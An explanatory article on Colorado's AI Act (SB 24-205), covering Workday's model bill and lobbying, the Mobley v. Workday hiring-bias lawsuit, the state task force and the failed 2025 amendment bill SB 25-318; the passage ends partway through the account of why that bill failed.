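# Workday's support for the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) and the fights over amending it

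## What the Colorado AI Act required and where Workday stood under it

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was meant to protect people from discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. Workday, a California company that sells human resources software, publicly welcomed it in May 2024. Lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups then fought over its terms for two years, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before any of its duties had taken effect.

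Employers use Workday's software to manage their staff and handle job applications. More than 11,500 organizations use it, according to company court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The filings cover three AI features for hiring. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Two different companies built these features. Workday also bought HiredScore, a maker of screening tools, in 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported. Customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday supplies the tools and employers do the hiring, and the Act divided its duties in much the same way.

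The bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, and the House approved it by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, though with reservations, as the law blog Workforce Bulletin noted. The law firm Jones Day's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protection Legislation* describes Colorado as the first state with comprehensive legislation on high-risk AI. The law's duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, but the legislature later pushed the date back to June 30.

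### Which systems and companies the Act covered

The act classed an AI system as "high-risk" if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got any of the following, or on the cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

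The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) required a substantial factor to be generated by an AI system, to assist in making the decision, and to be capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly included any AI prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision, so it was much broader than the test in Workday's own model bill. A ranking of job applicants easily meets it. Even if the recruiter makes the final decision, a score that moves someone from the first page of a list to the tenth can change who gets an interview. Fetch is a less certain case because it brings people in and does not rank new applicants, though someone it passed over might still have lost an opportunity.

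The Act did not treat systems intended for narrow procedural tasks as high-risk. It also excluded spreadsheets, databases, calculators, spell-checkers and about a dozen other everyday technologies, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability, religion, national origin or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" seems to tie the definition to existing discrimination law, so that a gap between two groups' results would not have been enough by itself to count as algorithmic discrimination. The definition also excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias, and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity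 or redress past discrimination.

The Act defined a "developer" as anyone doing business in Colorado who built or intentionally and substantially modified an AI system, and a "deployer" as anyone doing business there who used a high-risk system. Under these definitions, Workday would have been a developer and its customers deployers, but the Act never took effect, so no regulator or court applied it to any Workday product.

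A company could be both a developer and a deployer. A customer that deliberately changed a tool in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination would also have become a developer. It could have been hard to tell when a customer had done this with software that each customer configures for itself. Workday would also have been a deployer if it used its own tools to hire people in Colorado.

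### The duties on each side

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty covered the risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. An employer that used a tool in a way the vendor had neither intended nor agreed to would have been responsible for that use itself.

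Most of a developer's specific duties concerned information. It had to give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and of its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- summaries of the training data, and the system's purpose, benefits and known limitations, including discrimination risks;
- an account of how it had evaluated the system for performance and for discrimination before selling it, and what it had done to reduce the risks;
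- instructions on how to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it;
- whatever else the deployer needed to complete an impact assessment, as far as feasible.

The developer also had to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory, the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the developer had to disclose the risk to the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. It could withhold trade secrets from all of these disclosures.

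Deployers had more duties than developers because they dealt with the people affected. A deployer had to run a reasonable risk management program. What counted as reasonable depended partly on the deployer's size and on recognized standards, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantially modified version became available. The deployer could write the assessment or hire someone to write it, and the Act did not require an independent auditor. In a separate annual review, the deployer had to check that the system was not causing discrimination.

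The deployer also had duties to the person affected. Before the decision, it had to tell them that a high-risk AI system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it, and explain the system in plain language. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI had contributed, what data it had used, and where that data came from. It also had to give them a chance to correct wrong personal data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

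The Act partly exempted small employers. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees did not need a risk program, an impact assessment or its own website statement, provided that it did not train the system on its own data, used the system only in ways the developer had disclosed, and passed on any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to provide notices, corrections and appeals. Insurers and banks under comparable rules had separate exemptions. Work for certain federal agencies was also exempt, except when the system was used in employment or housing decisions, so the Act still covered hiring tools used in that work.

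### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the Act. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The Act gave individuals no right to sue over a violation, so a rejected applicant could complain to the attorney general's office but depended on it to act.

In such an enforcement case, if a company had complied with its listed duties and any rules the attorney general had added, the court would start with a "rebuttable presumption" that the company had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to bring evidence to the contrary. This was probably the Act's most valuable provision for a vendor, because "reasonable care" is a vague standard and the presumption turned much of it into a list of documents to produce. Failing to produce those documents was also a violation, so a company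 could not skip them and forgo the presumption.

The act also gave a company a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The company had to prove that it met both conditions.

The attorney general could require a developer to hand over its documentation, or a deployer its impact assessments and risk policy, within 90 days. These documents were exempt from the state's open records law, so a job applicant could not have used a records request to find out how a vendor had tested its ranking tool.

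### One employer, one tool, 500 applicants

Suppose a Colorado employer with 400 staff advertises customer service jobs and receives 500 applications, all from Colorado residents. It uses a vendor's tool to score each application against the job description, and its recruiters interview the top 50.

Much of the work comes before the ranking. The vendor has given the employer its documentation, including the tool's known weaknesses, and posted its public summary. The employer has used that material to write its impact assessment, is running a risk program and has posted its own summary. It then tells all 500 applicants that an AI system will help decide who gets an interview, what the system does and whom to contact.

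While the tool is ranking, the Act imposes few specific requirements. The employer must use reasonable care and carry out the monitoring it described in its assessment. The vendor has no specific duty to review this list of 500 names. If the recruiters ignored the ranking and read every application, the tool would probably not be a substantial factor, but the employer would then have little reason to pay for it.

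Afterward, 450 people have lost a chance at a job, and the employer owes each of them the reasons. One of them might learn that the tool gave her a low score for lack of recent experience, and see that it had misread the dates on her resume. She can have the dates corrected and appeal to a human reviewer. If even a tenth of the 450 appealed, the employer would have to carry out 45 reviews, nearly as many as the interviews it had planned. It is less clear what the employer owes the people whom the recruiters interviewed and then turned down, since the ranking had worked in their favor.

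Suppose 200 of the 500 applicants were 40 or older, and 8 of them made the top 50, compared with 42 of the 300 younger applicants. The older group's rate is 4 percent and the younger group's is 14 percent. The employer sees this gap in its annual review. The gap does not establish whether anything unlawful happened, because the ranking might have tracked something the job required. If the employer investigates and finds that the tool did discriminate, it has 90 days to notify the attorney general.

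The Act did not require an employer to tell the vendor about a bad result. If it did, and the report was credible, the vendor would have had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every other customer it knew to be using the tool. Those customers could have learned of the problem this way only if the employer reported it or the vendor's own testing found it.

### Mobley v. Workday

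Workday was already defending a discrimination lawsuit over its hiring tools when it welcomed the Act. Derek Mobley, who sued in February 2023, alleges that screening tools Workday provides to employers unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. On July 12, 2024, eight weeks after the governor signed the Act, a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers, on the theory that they had delegated part of their hiring to its tools (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which has a low bar for approval (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025), and more than 15,000 people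 have since joined. Workday denies responsibility. In filings of November 10, 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that for most of those who joined there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, Bot Mutiny reported. It asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

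The case rests on discrimination law that long predates the Colorado Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, list the statutes as Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Mobley's own claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Colorado Act expressly preserved all other legal claims and limited its presumption of reasonable care to enforcement actions by the attorney general, so even full compliance would not have given Workday that presumption against Mobley.

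It is also unclear whether the Act's required documentation would have revealed much to plaintiffs like Mobley. The court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, in a ruling that Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* timeline dates to June 2026. The Act would have required developers to describe their discrimination testing to customers but not to applicants, and it also exempted privileged material.

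## Workday's model bill and its backing for the 2024 law

Workday had written its own AI legislation before Colorado had a bill. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a confidential Workday draft that had apparently spread widely among state lawmakers and their aides. It was a model bill, which an interest group circulates in several states for lawmakers to adapt. Central parts of it closely resembled bills introduced between January 8 and February 15 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

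Chandler Morse, Workday's vice president for corporate affairs, was a leading figure in the lobbying. In October 2023 he told Maryland lawmakers that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals, and that states needed to settle on a common model so that regulation did not "collapse under its own weight". Nobody had introduced a bill in Maryland by the following March, but in California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted Morse in the press release for her bill as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Washington state representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and various other technology companies.

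### How the wording reached Colorado

The text of Colorado's law came largely from Connecticut. State Senator James Maroney had sponsored a data privacy law there that many other states copied. He wanted to do the same for AI, and convened a working group of legislators from around the country. He told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Key language in his own bill, introduced on February 7, matched the model nearly word for word. On March 1, a second Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the working group.

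Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sat on the group's steering committee with Maroney, whom he knew from their work on privacy. Rodriguez's bill "borrowed heavily" from Maroney's, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He introduced it on April 10, less than six weeks after Workday's presentation. The plan was for states to pass one consistent law while the federal government delayed, according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*. On April 24, a Colorado Senate committee approved Rodriguez's bill 3 to 2, and the Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's. Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, and Maroney's bill then died in the state House one day before Colorado's passed.

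Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a small Colorado AI company, wrote to the Colorado committee that the bill was a "copypasted version" of Connecticut's. In written testimony of April 24, 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued that industry had shaped the Connecticut bill far more than workers or consumers had. A Connecticut working group that helped shape it had four members from AI companies and their trade groups and none from unions or civil rights organizations. CDT added that key parts of "sections 1-3 of the bill" paralleled Workday's model bill "almost verbatim".

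CDT was probably describing Connecticut's bill, because the remark comes in a list of points about Connecticut's legislation and the Colorado bill put its definitions and its duties for developers and deployers together in section 1. The difference matters little if Colorado copied the same passages. But CDT did not compare Workday's draft with Rodriguez's bill line by line, and its testimony linked to The Record's article, which appeared before Rodriguez introduced his bill.

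Workday sent Maroney a draft, he considered it, very similar language appeared in his bill, and Rodriguez worked from that bill. This is fairly good evidence that Workday influenced the Colorado bill indirectly, but it does not establish that Workday wrote any of the Colorado text or discussed it with Rodriguez. Matching text also does not show who wrote a phrase first, and Microsoft and other companies were offering legislators guidance at the same time. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, where the bills also resembled its model. If that is true, the wording could spread between legislatures without Workday's help, and it might have reached Colorado that way.

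### Three tests for which tools the law covers

Workday's most disputed wording was its test for which tools the rules would cover. Colorado's bill had a somewhat wider test when it was introduced and a much wider one when it was enacted. The second row below comes from *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) as Rodriguez introduced it, and the third from the version the Colorado General Assembly enacted.

| Version | What brought a tool under the rules | How much its output had to matter |
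|---|---|---|
| Workday's model bill | Someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or specifically modified it, for the role | It had to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision |
| Colorado bill as introduced | Someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or intentionally and substantially modified it, for the role | It had to make the decision or be "a key factor" in a human's decision-making, such as a score used as "a primary factor" |
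| Colorado Act as signed | What it did "when deployed" | It had to make the decision, or assist in it and be "capable of altering the outcome" |

Under the wording in the first row, a tool had to control the decision to be covered, while under the last row it only had to be able to change the decision. Coverage under Workday's wording and the introduced bill also depended largely on what the vendor had built and advertised the tool to do, whereas under the signed Act it depended on what the tool did in use.

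In the earlier example, an employer used a vendor's scores to choose 50 of 500 applicants to interview. If the vendor advertised the tool as an aid for recruiters, who make the final choice, the model bill would probably exempt it. The score in practice ended 450 people's chances, but the vendor did not build or market the tool to be the controlling factor, and the employer did not modify it. The introduced bill would probably have covered the tool, because the recruiters used its score as a primary factor. The vendor could still have argued that it never marketed the tool for that role. It could also have claimed an exemption for systems that perform "a preparatory task" to an assessment, since choosing whom to interview might count as preparation for choosing whom to hire. The signed Act dropped that exemption and would fairly clearly have covered the tool.

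Now suppose the recruiters read all 500 applications and give the score so little weight that it moves only a few borderline candidates on or off the list of 50. The score does not control the list, and it would be hard to call it a key factor. The Act would still have covered the tool, because the score can change who gets an interview.

By this measure, Workday praised a law considerably broader than its own model. The difference would have mattered for its products. In *Written Testimony of Josh Lannin* (2023), Lannin, a Workday vice president, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company designs its tools so that "a human is always the ultimate decision-maker". If regulators had accepted that description, Workday's hiring tools would probably have fallen outside its model bill. Lannin also said that the company's internal reviews treat AI tools for hiring and promotion as high-risk,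 so Workday was already using a wider definition internally than the one it offered legislators.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2024) shows that the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted an amendment without objection on April 24. The amendment replaced the bill's entire text. An amendment filed next to that day's testimony, apparently the same one, already used a test based on what a system did "when deployed". CDT had asked the committee to drop the "substantial factor" requirement, or at least to adopt Connecticut's definition, which it said covered any use of AI that could alter the outcome. The signed Act uses almost exactly Connecticut's definition. CDT's letter may have helped, but the sponsors had probably drafted the complete rewrite before the hearing, and they had already been following Connecticut's text.

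Connecticut had evidently changed its test too. The Record found the model bill's "controlling factor" line, with slight variations, in at least six states' bills, including Connecticut's. By late April, according to CDT, Connecticut had a much broader test. The link that had brought Workday's language to Colorado therefore probably brought the correction too.

### The critics' case and Workday's replies

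Critics objected mainly to the coverage test. Matt Scherer of CDT told The Record that the "controlling factor" line "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Employers nearly always say that a person makes the final decision, even if that person simply follows the tool's ranking. An employer that took this position would not have to tell applicants about the tool, and applicants who do not know about it cannot dispute the employer's account. CDT raised the same objection to the introduced Colorado bill in its testimony, warning that vendors could escape the rules with a disclaimer in their marketing, and that companies using their tools could do so by having a human "rubber-stamp" the recommendations.

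Workday replied that the law should distinguish between AI that controls a decision and AI that informs a person who remains "accountable for a final decision". The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a manager who reads a summary and then interviews the candidate is in a different position from one who never sees the candidate's name. But Workday did not say in its reply who would check which of these is happening. In the 500-applicant example, an informed person is in charge of the 50 interviews, but possibly nobody looks at the other 450 applications.

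CDT had some evidence from New York City, whose AI hiring law applies only to tools with a dominant effect on the decision. It cited a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society, which found that few companies were doing the audits or making the disclosures the law required. The finding fits the loophole argument, although companies may also have been ignoring the law. It also suggests that an audit requirement does little if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies.

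The second complaint was that the model bill relied on self-written impact assessments instead of independent audits. Workday called these assessments a "tried and tested tool". That description has some basis, since BSA (2024), a software trade group to which Workday belongs, pointed out that three state privacy laws already required them and seven more soon would. However, privacy assessments don't test for hiring discrimination, and CDT said that vendors had already published misleading assessments, some based on data they seemed to have picked to look good. CDT wanted assessors with full access to the system and no financial ties to the company during the previous five years. The Act did not require such assessors. States have since moved further away from bias audits and toward disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*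 (2026).

The third complaint was that workers could not sue. "Most people expect that if they're discriminated against in employment that they can sue," Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Record. Workday pointed to public enforcement, citing the California bill it supported, under which the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. Critics answered that these offices lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace. Colorado's Act had fewer enforcers than the California bill. The introduced version let district attorneys enforce it alongside the attorney general, but the final version left only the attorney general. In Colorado, though, workers could still bring discrimination claims like Derek Mobley's, which the Act left intact.

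The Act therefore left out Workday's narrow coverage test but kept two other features of its model, self-written assessments and no new right to sue. CDT gained more than the Act's enforcement provisions suggest. The bill as introduced gave rejected applicants no explanation. CDT asked for one, along with a chance to correct the information, and the Act gave applicants both, as well as an appeal.

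### Workday's statement and where other companies stood

Workday congratulated Governor Polis when he signed the bill on May 17. It called the law "a critical first step" and said it hoped other states would align with it for "a much-needed common approach to AI regulation", Pluribus News reported. Workday was publicly more supportive of the law than Polis, who had signed it with reservations.

Workday was also warmer toward the bill than most of its industry. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents technology companies from startups to global brands, had opposed the bill in an April 24 letter. The association called "reasonable care" vague and warned that disclosures could expose developers to lawsuits and help bad actors. It thought the costs would fall hardest on small and medium-sized firms. It also objected that "substantial factor" was too broad, while CDT told the same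 committee that day that the term was too narrow.

BSA took a position between these two. In its letter it praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses, its division of duties between developers and deployers, and the absence of a right to sue. It also asked for changes, and most of them failed:

- BSA wanted "consequential decision" limited to eligibility, meaning whether a person gets the job or the loan. The Act adopted some of this wording but still covered cost and terms.
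- It wanted developers excused from explaining how a person should monitor a system in use. The Act kept this duty.
- It wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, and the developer's duty to warn other customers. The Act kept both.
- It wanted to remove a section on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators removed it, to narrow the bill and meet stakeholders' concerns, according to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*.
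- It wanted clear duties in the statute and no broad rulemaking. The Act gave the attorney general power to make rules.

After the signing, BSA's Craig Albright complained that parts of the law did not reflect the roles of different businesses, and urged Congress to pass a federal law. Workday's statement, as Pluribus News quoted it, contained no such complaint. BSA's letter lists Workday as a member, but Workday may not have agreed with every request in it.

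Workday's own part in the Colorado debate is hard to find. Colorado lobbyists disclose their clients' positions on bills, and the copy of the SB 24-205 disclosures on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy has no entry for Workday. It lists Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and the trade group TechNet as seeking amendments, and the Consumer Technology Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as opposed. Consumer Reports was the only organization registered in support. Workday is also not known to have sent the Senate committee its own letter or testified at a hearing.

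Workday's absence from the disclosures does not prove that it stayed out of the debate, since BSA has no entry either and wrote the committee a detailed letter. But Workday's only documented support for the Colorado bill is a statement it made after the bill had passed, and its documented lobbying took place in other states and in Maroney's working group.

### Why Workday supported regulation

Workday says it supports regulation because AI needs public trust. "People won't use technology they don't trust," Lannin told the Senate subcommittee. He said the whole industry had to address the lack of public trust, and that Workday strongly supported new rules for AI used in hiring, promotion and firing. He testified more than five months before Rodriguez introduced his bill, and Workday says it has worked on AI regulation since 2019, well before Mobley sued. So the lawsuit cannot explain why the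 company became interested, although it may have affected which rules it preferred.

A second explanation is that Workday wanted uniform state laws. A vendor that sells the same product in every state saves money if the states have the same law, even if it dislikes some of the terms. Morse argued for uniformity consistently in 2023, and it was also the request in the May 2024 statement. BSA likewise urged Colorado to stay aligned with Connecticut's bill.

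Critics suspect that Workday wanted weak rules in place before legislators could write strict ones. The model bill supports this reading, since Workday could have endorsed regulation while keeping its own tools largely exempt. Workday's praise for the final Act fits less well, because the Act would almost certainly have covered those tools. Workday may have been willing to accept the broader test in exchange for avoiding audits and private lawsuits. Bedayn (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI’s hidden role*, that AI companies had pushed for enforcement by the attorney general alone.

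Large companies may also have had less to fear from the Act than their smaller rivals. Bedayn found that larger AI companies had "more or less been on board" with such bills, while a group of Colorado startups said that only the largest companies could meet the requirements. Workday was unusually well prepared because it had helped develop the federal AI risk framework that the Act used as a standard. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a case study of how Workday applied the framework, the first such study of any organization. There is no direct evidence that Workday supported the Act to burden its competitors, but it had already done some of the work that they would have had to start.

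Uniformity seems the best supported of these explanations, because Workday kept asking for it after the coverage test had changed to its disadvantage. The May statement is weak evidence for any of them, though, because Workday gave up very little by making it. The Act's duties were more than 20 months away, the governor had already asked for changes, and Workday had not committed itself to defending any particular provision.

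## The task force and the failed 2025 amendment bill

When Governor Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, he told legislators in a letter that he was doing so "with reservations" and urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that he wanted legislators to refine definitions such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions", and to reconsider the Act's complicated compliance rules. He also wanted federal action to make AI rules more uniform, whereas Workday had asked other states to align with Colorado.

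Business groups pressed Polis to go further. A week later, the lenders' association AFSA and other trade groups complained in *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left most of their concerns unaddressed. Neither Workday nor BSA signed the letter. Bryan Leach, chief executive of the shopping-rewards company Ibotta, was another critic, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024).

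On June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez publicly promised to revise the law. They said they would limit it to the most high-risk systems and focus on the developers of those systems, sparing smaller companies that use AI in software they buy. They also planned to replace up-front disclosure with investigations after the fact, and to redefine a consumer's "appeal" as a complaint to the attorney general. They would consider further help for young companies and a delay so that Colorado's rules could match other states'.

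This was a large retreat for Rodriguez, because notices, explanations and appeals were most of what his Act gave a rejected job applicant. Less disclosure would have meant less paperwork, but a law aimed at developers would have moved more of the remaining burden from Workday's customers to Workday. Representative Brianna Titone, the Act's lead sponsor in the House, did not sign the letter.

### The task force

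The legislature had already created a body to study the same questions. House Bill 24-1468 turned a facial recognition task force into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and enlarged it from 15 to 26 members, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024). Rodriguez, the chair, and Titone, the vice chair, had both sponsored the Act.

The remaining members were two other legislators and 22 people from outside the legislature. Business members included Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. On the other side were Kjersten Forseth of the state's union federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO; Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports; and Matt Scherer of CDT, who had attacked the "controlling factor" test in Workday's model bill. The task force met six times between August 29,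 2024 and January 31, 2025, mostly to hear presentations. According to the newsletter Byte Back, members soon split into industry and public interest camps and found little to agree on.

Both camps set out their demands on December 20. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) made five main proposals on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber: narrower definitions, complaints to the attorney general in place of appeals, a chance to cure violations, disclosures to the attorney general only with reasonable cause to investigate, and no mandatory self-reporting. Most of these followed the June letter. The public interest coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, explained that unions, civil rights groups and consumer groups wanted to keep the Act's broad coverage and direct notices.

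Workday does not appear in the records of these meetings. *Report and Recommendations* (2025), by Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, lists presenters including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and BSA, but not Workday. The report names the task force's members without their employers. Other records identify the employers or affiliations of 12 of the 22 outside members, and none of the 12 worked for Workday. There is no sign that any of the other ten did, but the list alone cannot rule it out.

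Workday's closest connection to the task force is its trade group, BSA. BSA gave a presentation in September and submitted a marked-up copy of the Act in December, which the Colorado General Assembly posted online. Both presented BSA's positions, and nothing shows whether Workday helped write them or agreed with them.

The task force's February 2025 report recommended further talks and sorted the disputed issues into four groups by how close the parties were:

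- The parties apparently agreed on a handful of "relatively minor" changes. The report gives no examples.
- They seemed able to agree, with more time, on a clearer definition of "consequential decision", the list of exemptions, the documents developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.
- Some changes depended on others. Industry's definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, was tied to the dispute over companies' duty to prevent it, and changes to reporting to the attorney general were tied to what consumers would learn directly.
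- They firmly disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, a chance to cure violations, trade secrets, appeals, and the attorney general's rulemaking, possibly along with the start date.

The easiest items were the least important. The task force made no substantive recommendation on the Act's coverage test or its duty of care, which left Rodriguez to find a compromise in the three months before the session ended.

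### What SB 25-318 would have changed

Rodriguez introduced his amendment bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the end of the session, with Titone as House sponsor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) included concessions on several of industry's main points but also added duties.

The bill redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of local, state or federal anti-discrimination law. The wording was close to that in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Developers and deployers would have gained certainty, since they could look to laws they already had to follow. The practical change might have been small, because the Act's definition already covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact.

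Removing the duty of care mattered more. The bill would have repealed the requirement that developers and deployers use reasonable care against discrimination, along with the presumption protecting companies that had complied with their other duties. The attorney general could still have acted over missing documents or notices, but not over a general failure to take care. This would have helped vendors and employers and hurt applicants, though applicants would have kept their rights under other discrimination laws.

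The bill would also have ended mandatory reporting of discrimination to the attorney general. Developers would no longer have had to warn their other customers either, a change BSA had requested without success in 2024. If one employer found that a ranking tool discriminated against older applicants, the vendor could have kept that from every other employer using it. To partly offset this, the bill would have required developers to keep their records for at least three years after they stopped selling a system, and the attorney general could have demanded them.

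The bill would have kept the term "substantial factor", but it would no longer have triggered every duty. Risk programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals would have applied only if the AI made the decision or was its "principal basis", meaning that an employer used the output without meaningful human involvement. To count as meaningfully involved, a person had to consider the available data properly and have the authority to change the result. In the earlier example, an employer whose recruiters read all 500 applications would probably have avoided these duties. Its case would have been much weaker if they opened only the top 50, since nobody would have considered the other 450.

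The 2025 test partly revived the idea behind Workday's "controlling factor" test, because a tool that only advised an attentive recruiter would have been exempt from the heavier duties. But it depended on what the recruiter did, not on how the vendor built or marketed the tool. It also still required the notices. There is no evidence that Workday asked for it.

The bill would also have exempted developers of openly available models from most duties, along with some developers that did not promote their systems for consequential decisions or that disclaimed such uses in their contracts. These exemptions would have suited makers of general-purpose AI better than Workday, which sells tools specifically for hiring. Workday was far too large for another exemption, which would have excused small, young developers from some documentation if they had revenue under $5 million, less than $10 million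 from outside investors, and few enough decisions made with their systems.

### Larger exemptions for employers

SB 25-318 would have sharply raised the Act's 50-employee limit for a partial exemption, then lowered it in steps. It would also have created a separate exemption for employers that used AI only to recruit or hire outside candidates.

| Period | General exemption, by employees worldwide | Hiring exemption, by employees worldwide |
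|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2027 | Fewer than 500, from January 2027 | Any number |
| April 2027 to March 2028 | Fewer than 500 | Fewer than 500 |
| April 2028 to March 2029 | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 500 |
| April 2029 to March 2030 | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 250 |
| From April 2030 | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 15 |

The general exemption removed the duties to run a risk program, publish a website statement, and offer corrections and appeals. The hiring exemption removed all of the bill's deployer duties, including notices to applicants. To qualify for either, an employer had to use the tool as the developer intended and pass on any suitable impact assessment from the developer, among other conditions.

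The employer in the earlier example, with 400 staff, could have used the hiring exemption until the end of March 2029. Until then, its 450 unsuccessful applicants would have had no right under the law to learn that a tool had ranked them or why they had scored badly. Of the bill's changes, this one was the most directly relevant to Workday's business because it would have made hiring tools easier for Workday's customers to use, though large employers would have benefited for only a year.

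The bill would have required employers outside the exemption to give more detailed notices that named the AI system and its developer, described what the system evaluated and how, and explained the role of any humans in the decision. An applicant rejected by a Workday customer could have learned that Workday made the tool, which would have been useful to anyone considering a lawsuit like Derek Mobley's. The employer would also have had to give its reasons within 30 days, and would have been barred from using the system if it could not make accurate disclosures.

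Job applicants would have lost the right to appeal in most cases. The bill exempted "competitive" decisions, in which choosing one person means rejecting another, and gave a job with no remaining openings as an example. It also exempted decisions with a deadline set in advance. Once the employer had filled its customer service jobs, it would have owed none of the 450 applicants an appeal, even if the tool had misread a resume. This would have saved employers a great deal of work, but it would have removed the remedy when applicants were most likely to need it.

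Industry had asked for more room to fix mistakes, but the bill's terms for curing violations were stricter than the Act's. A company would have had to fix a violation within seven days of discovering it and show that the violation was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 people.

The bill would also have set different start dates for different duties. Companies would have had to notify applicants from May 1, 2026, while the requirements for developer documentation, risk programs and impact assessments would have started on January 1, 2027. The attorney general could not have enforced any of these duties before the January date, so for the first eight months, notices would have depended on companies' willingness to comply.

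### Why the bill failed

By the May 5 committee hearing, Rodriguez was offering to delay the Act's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill outright, and Saunders, speaking for the association, wanted a delay until the end of 2026. When Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was at least an improvement, she replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments.

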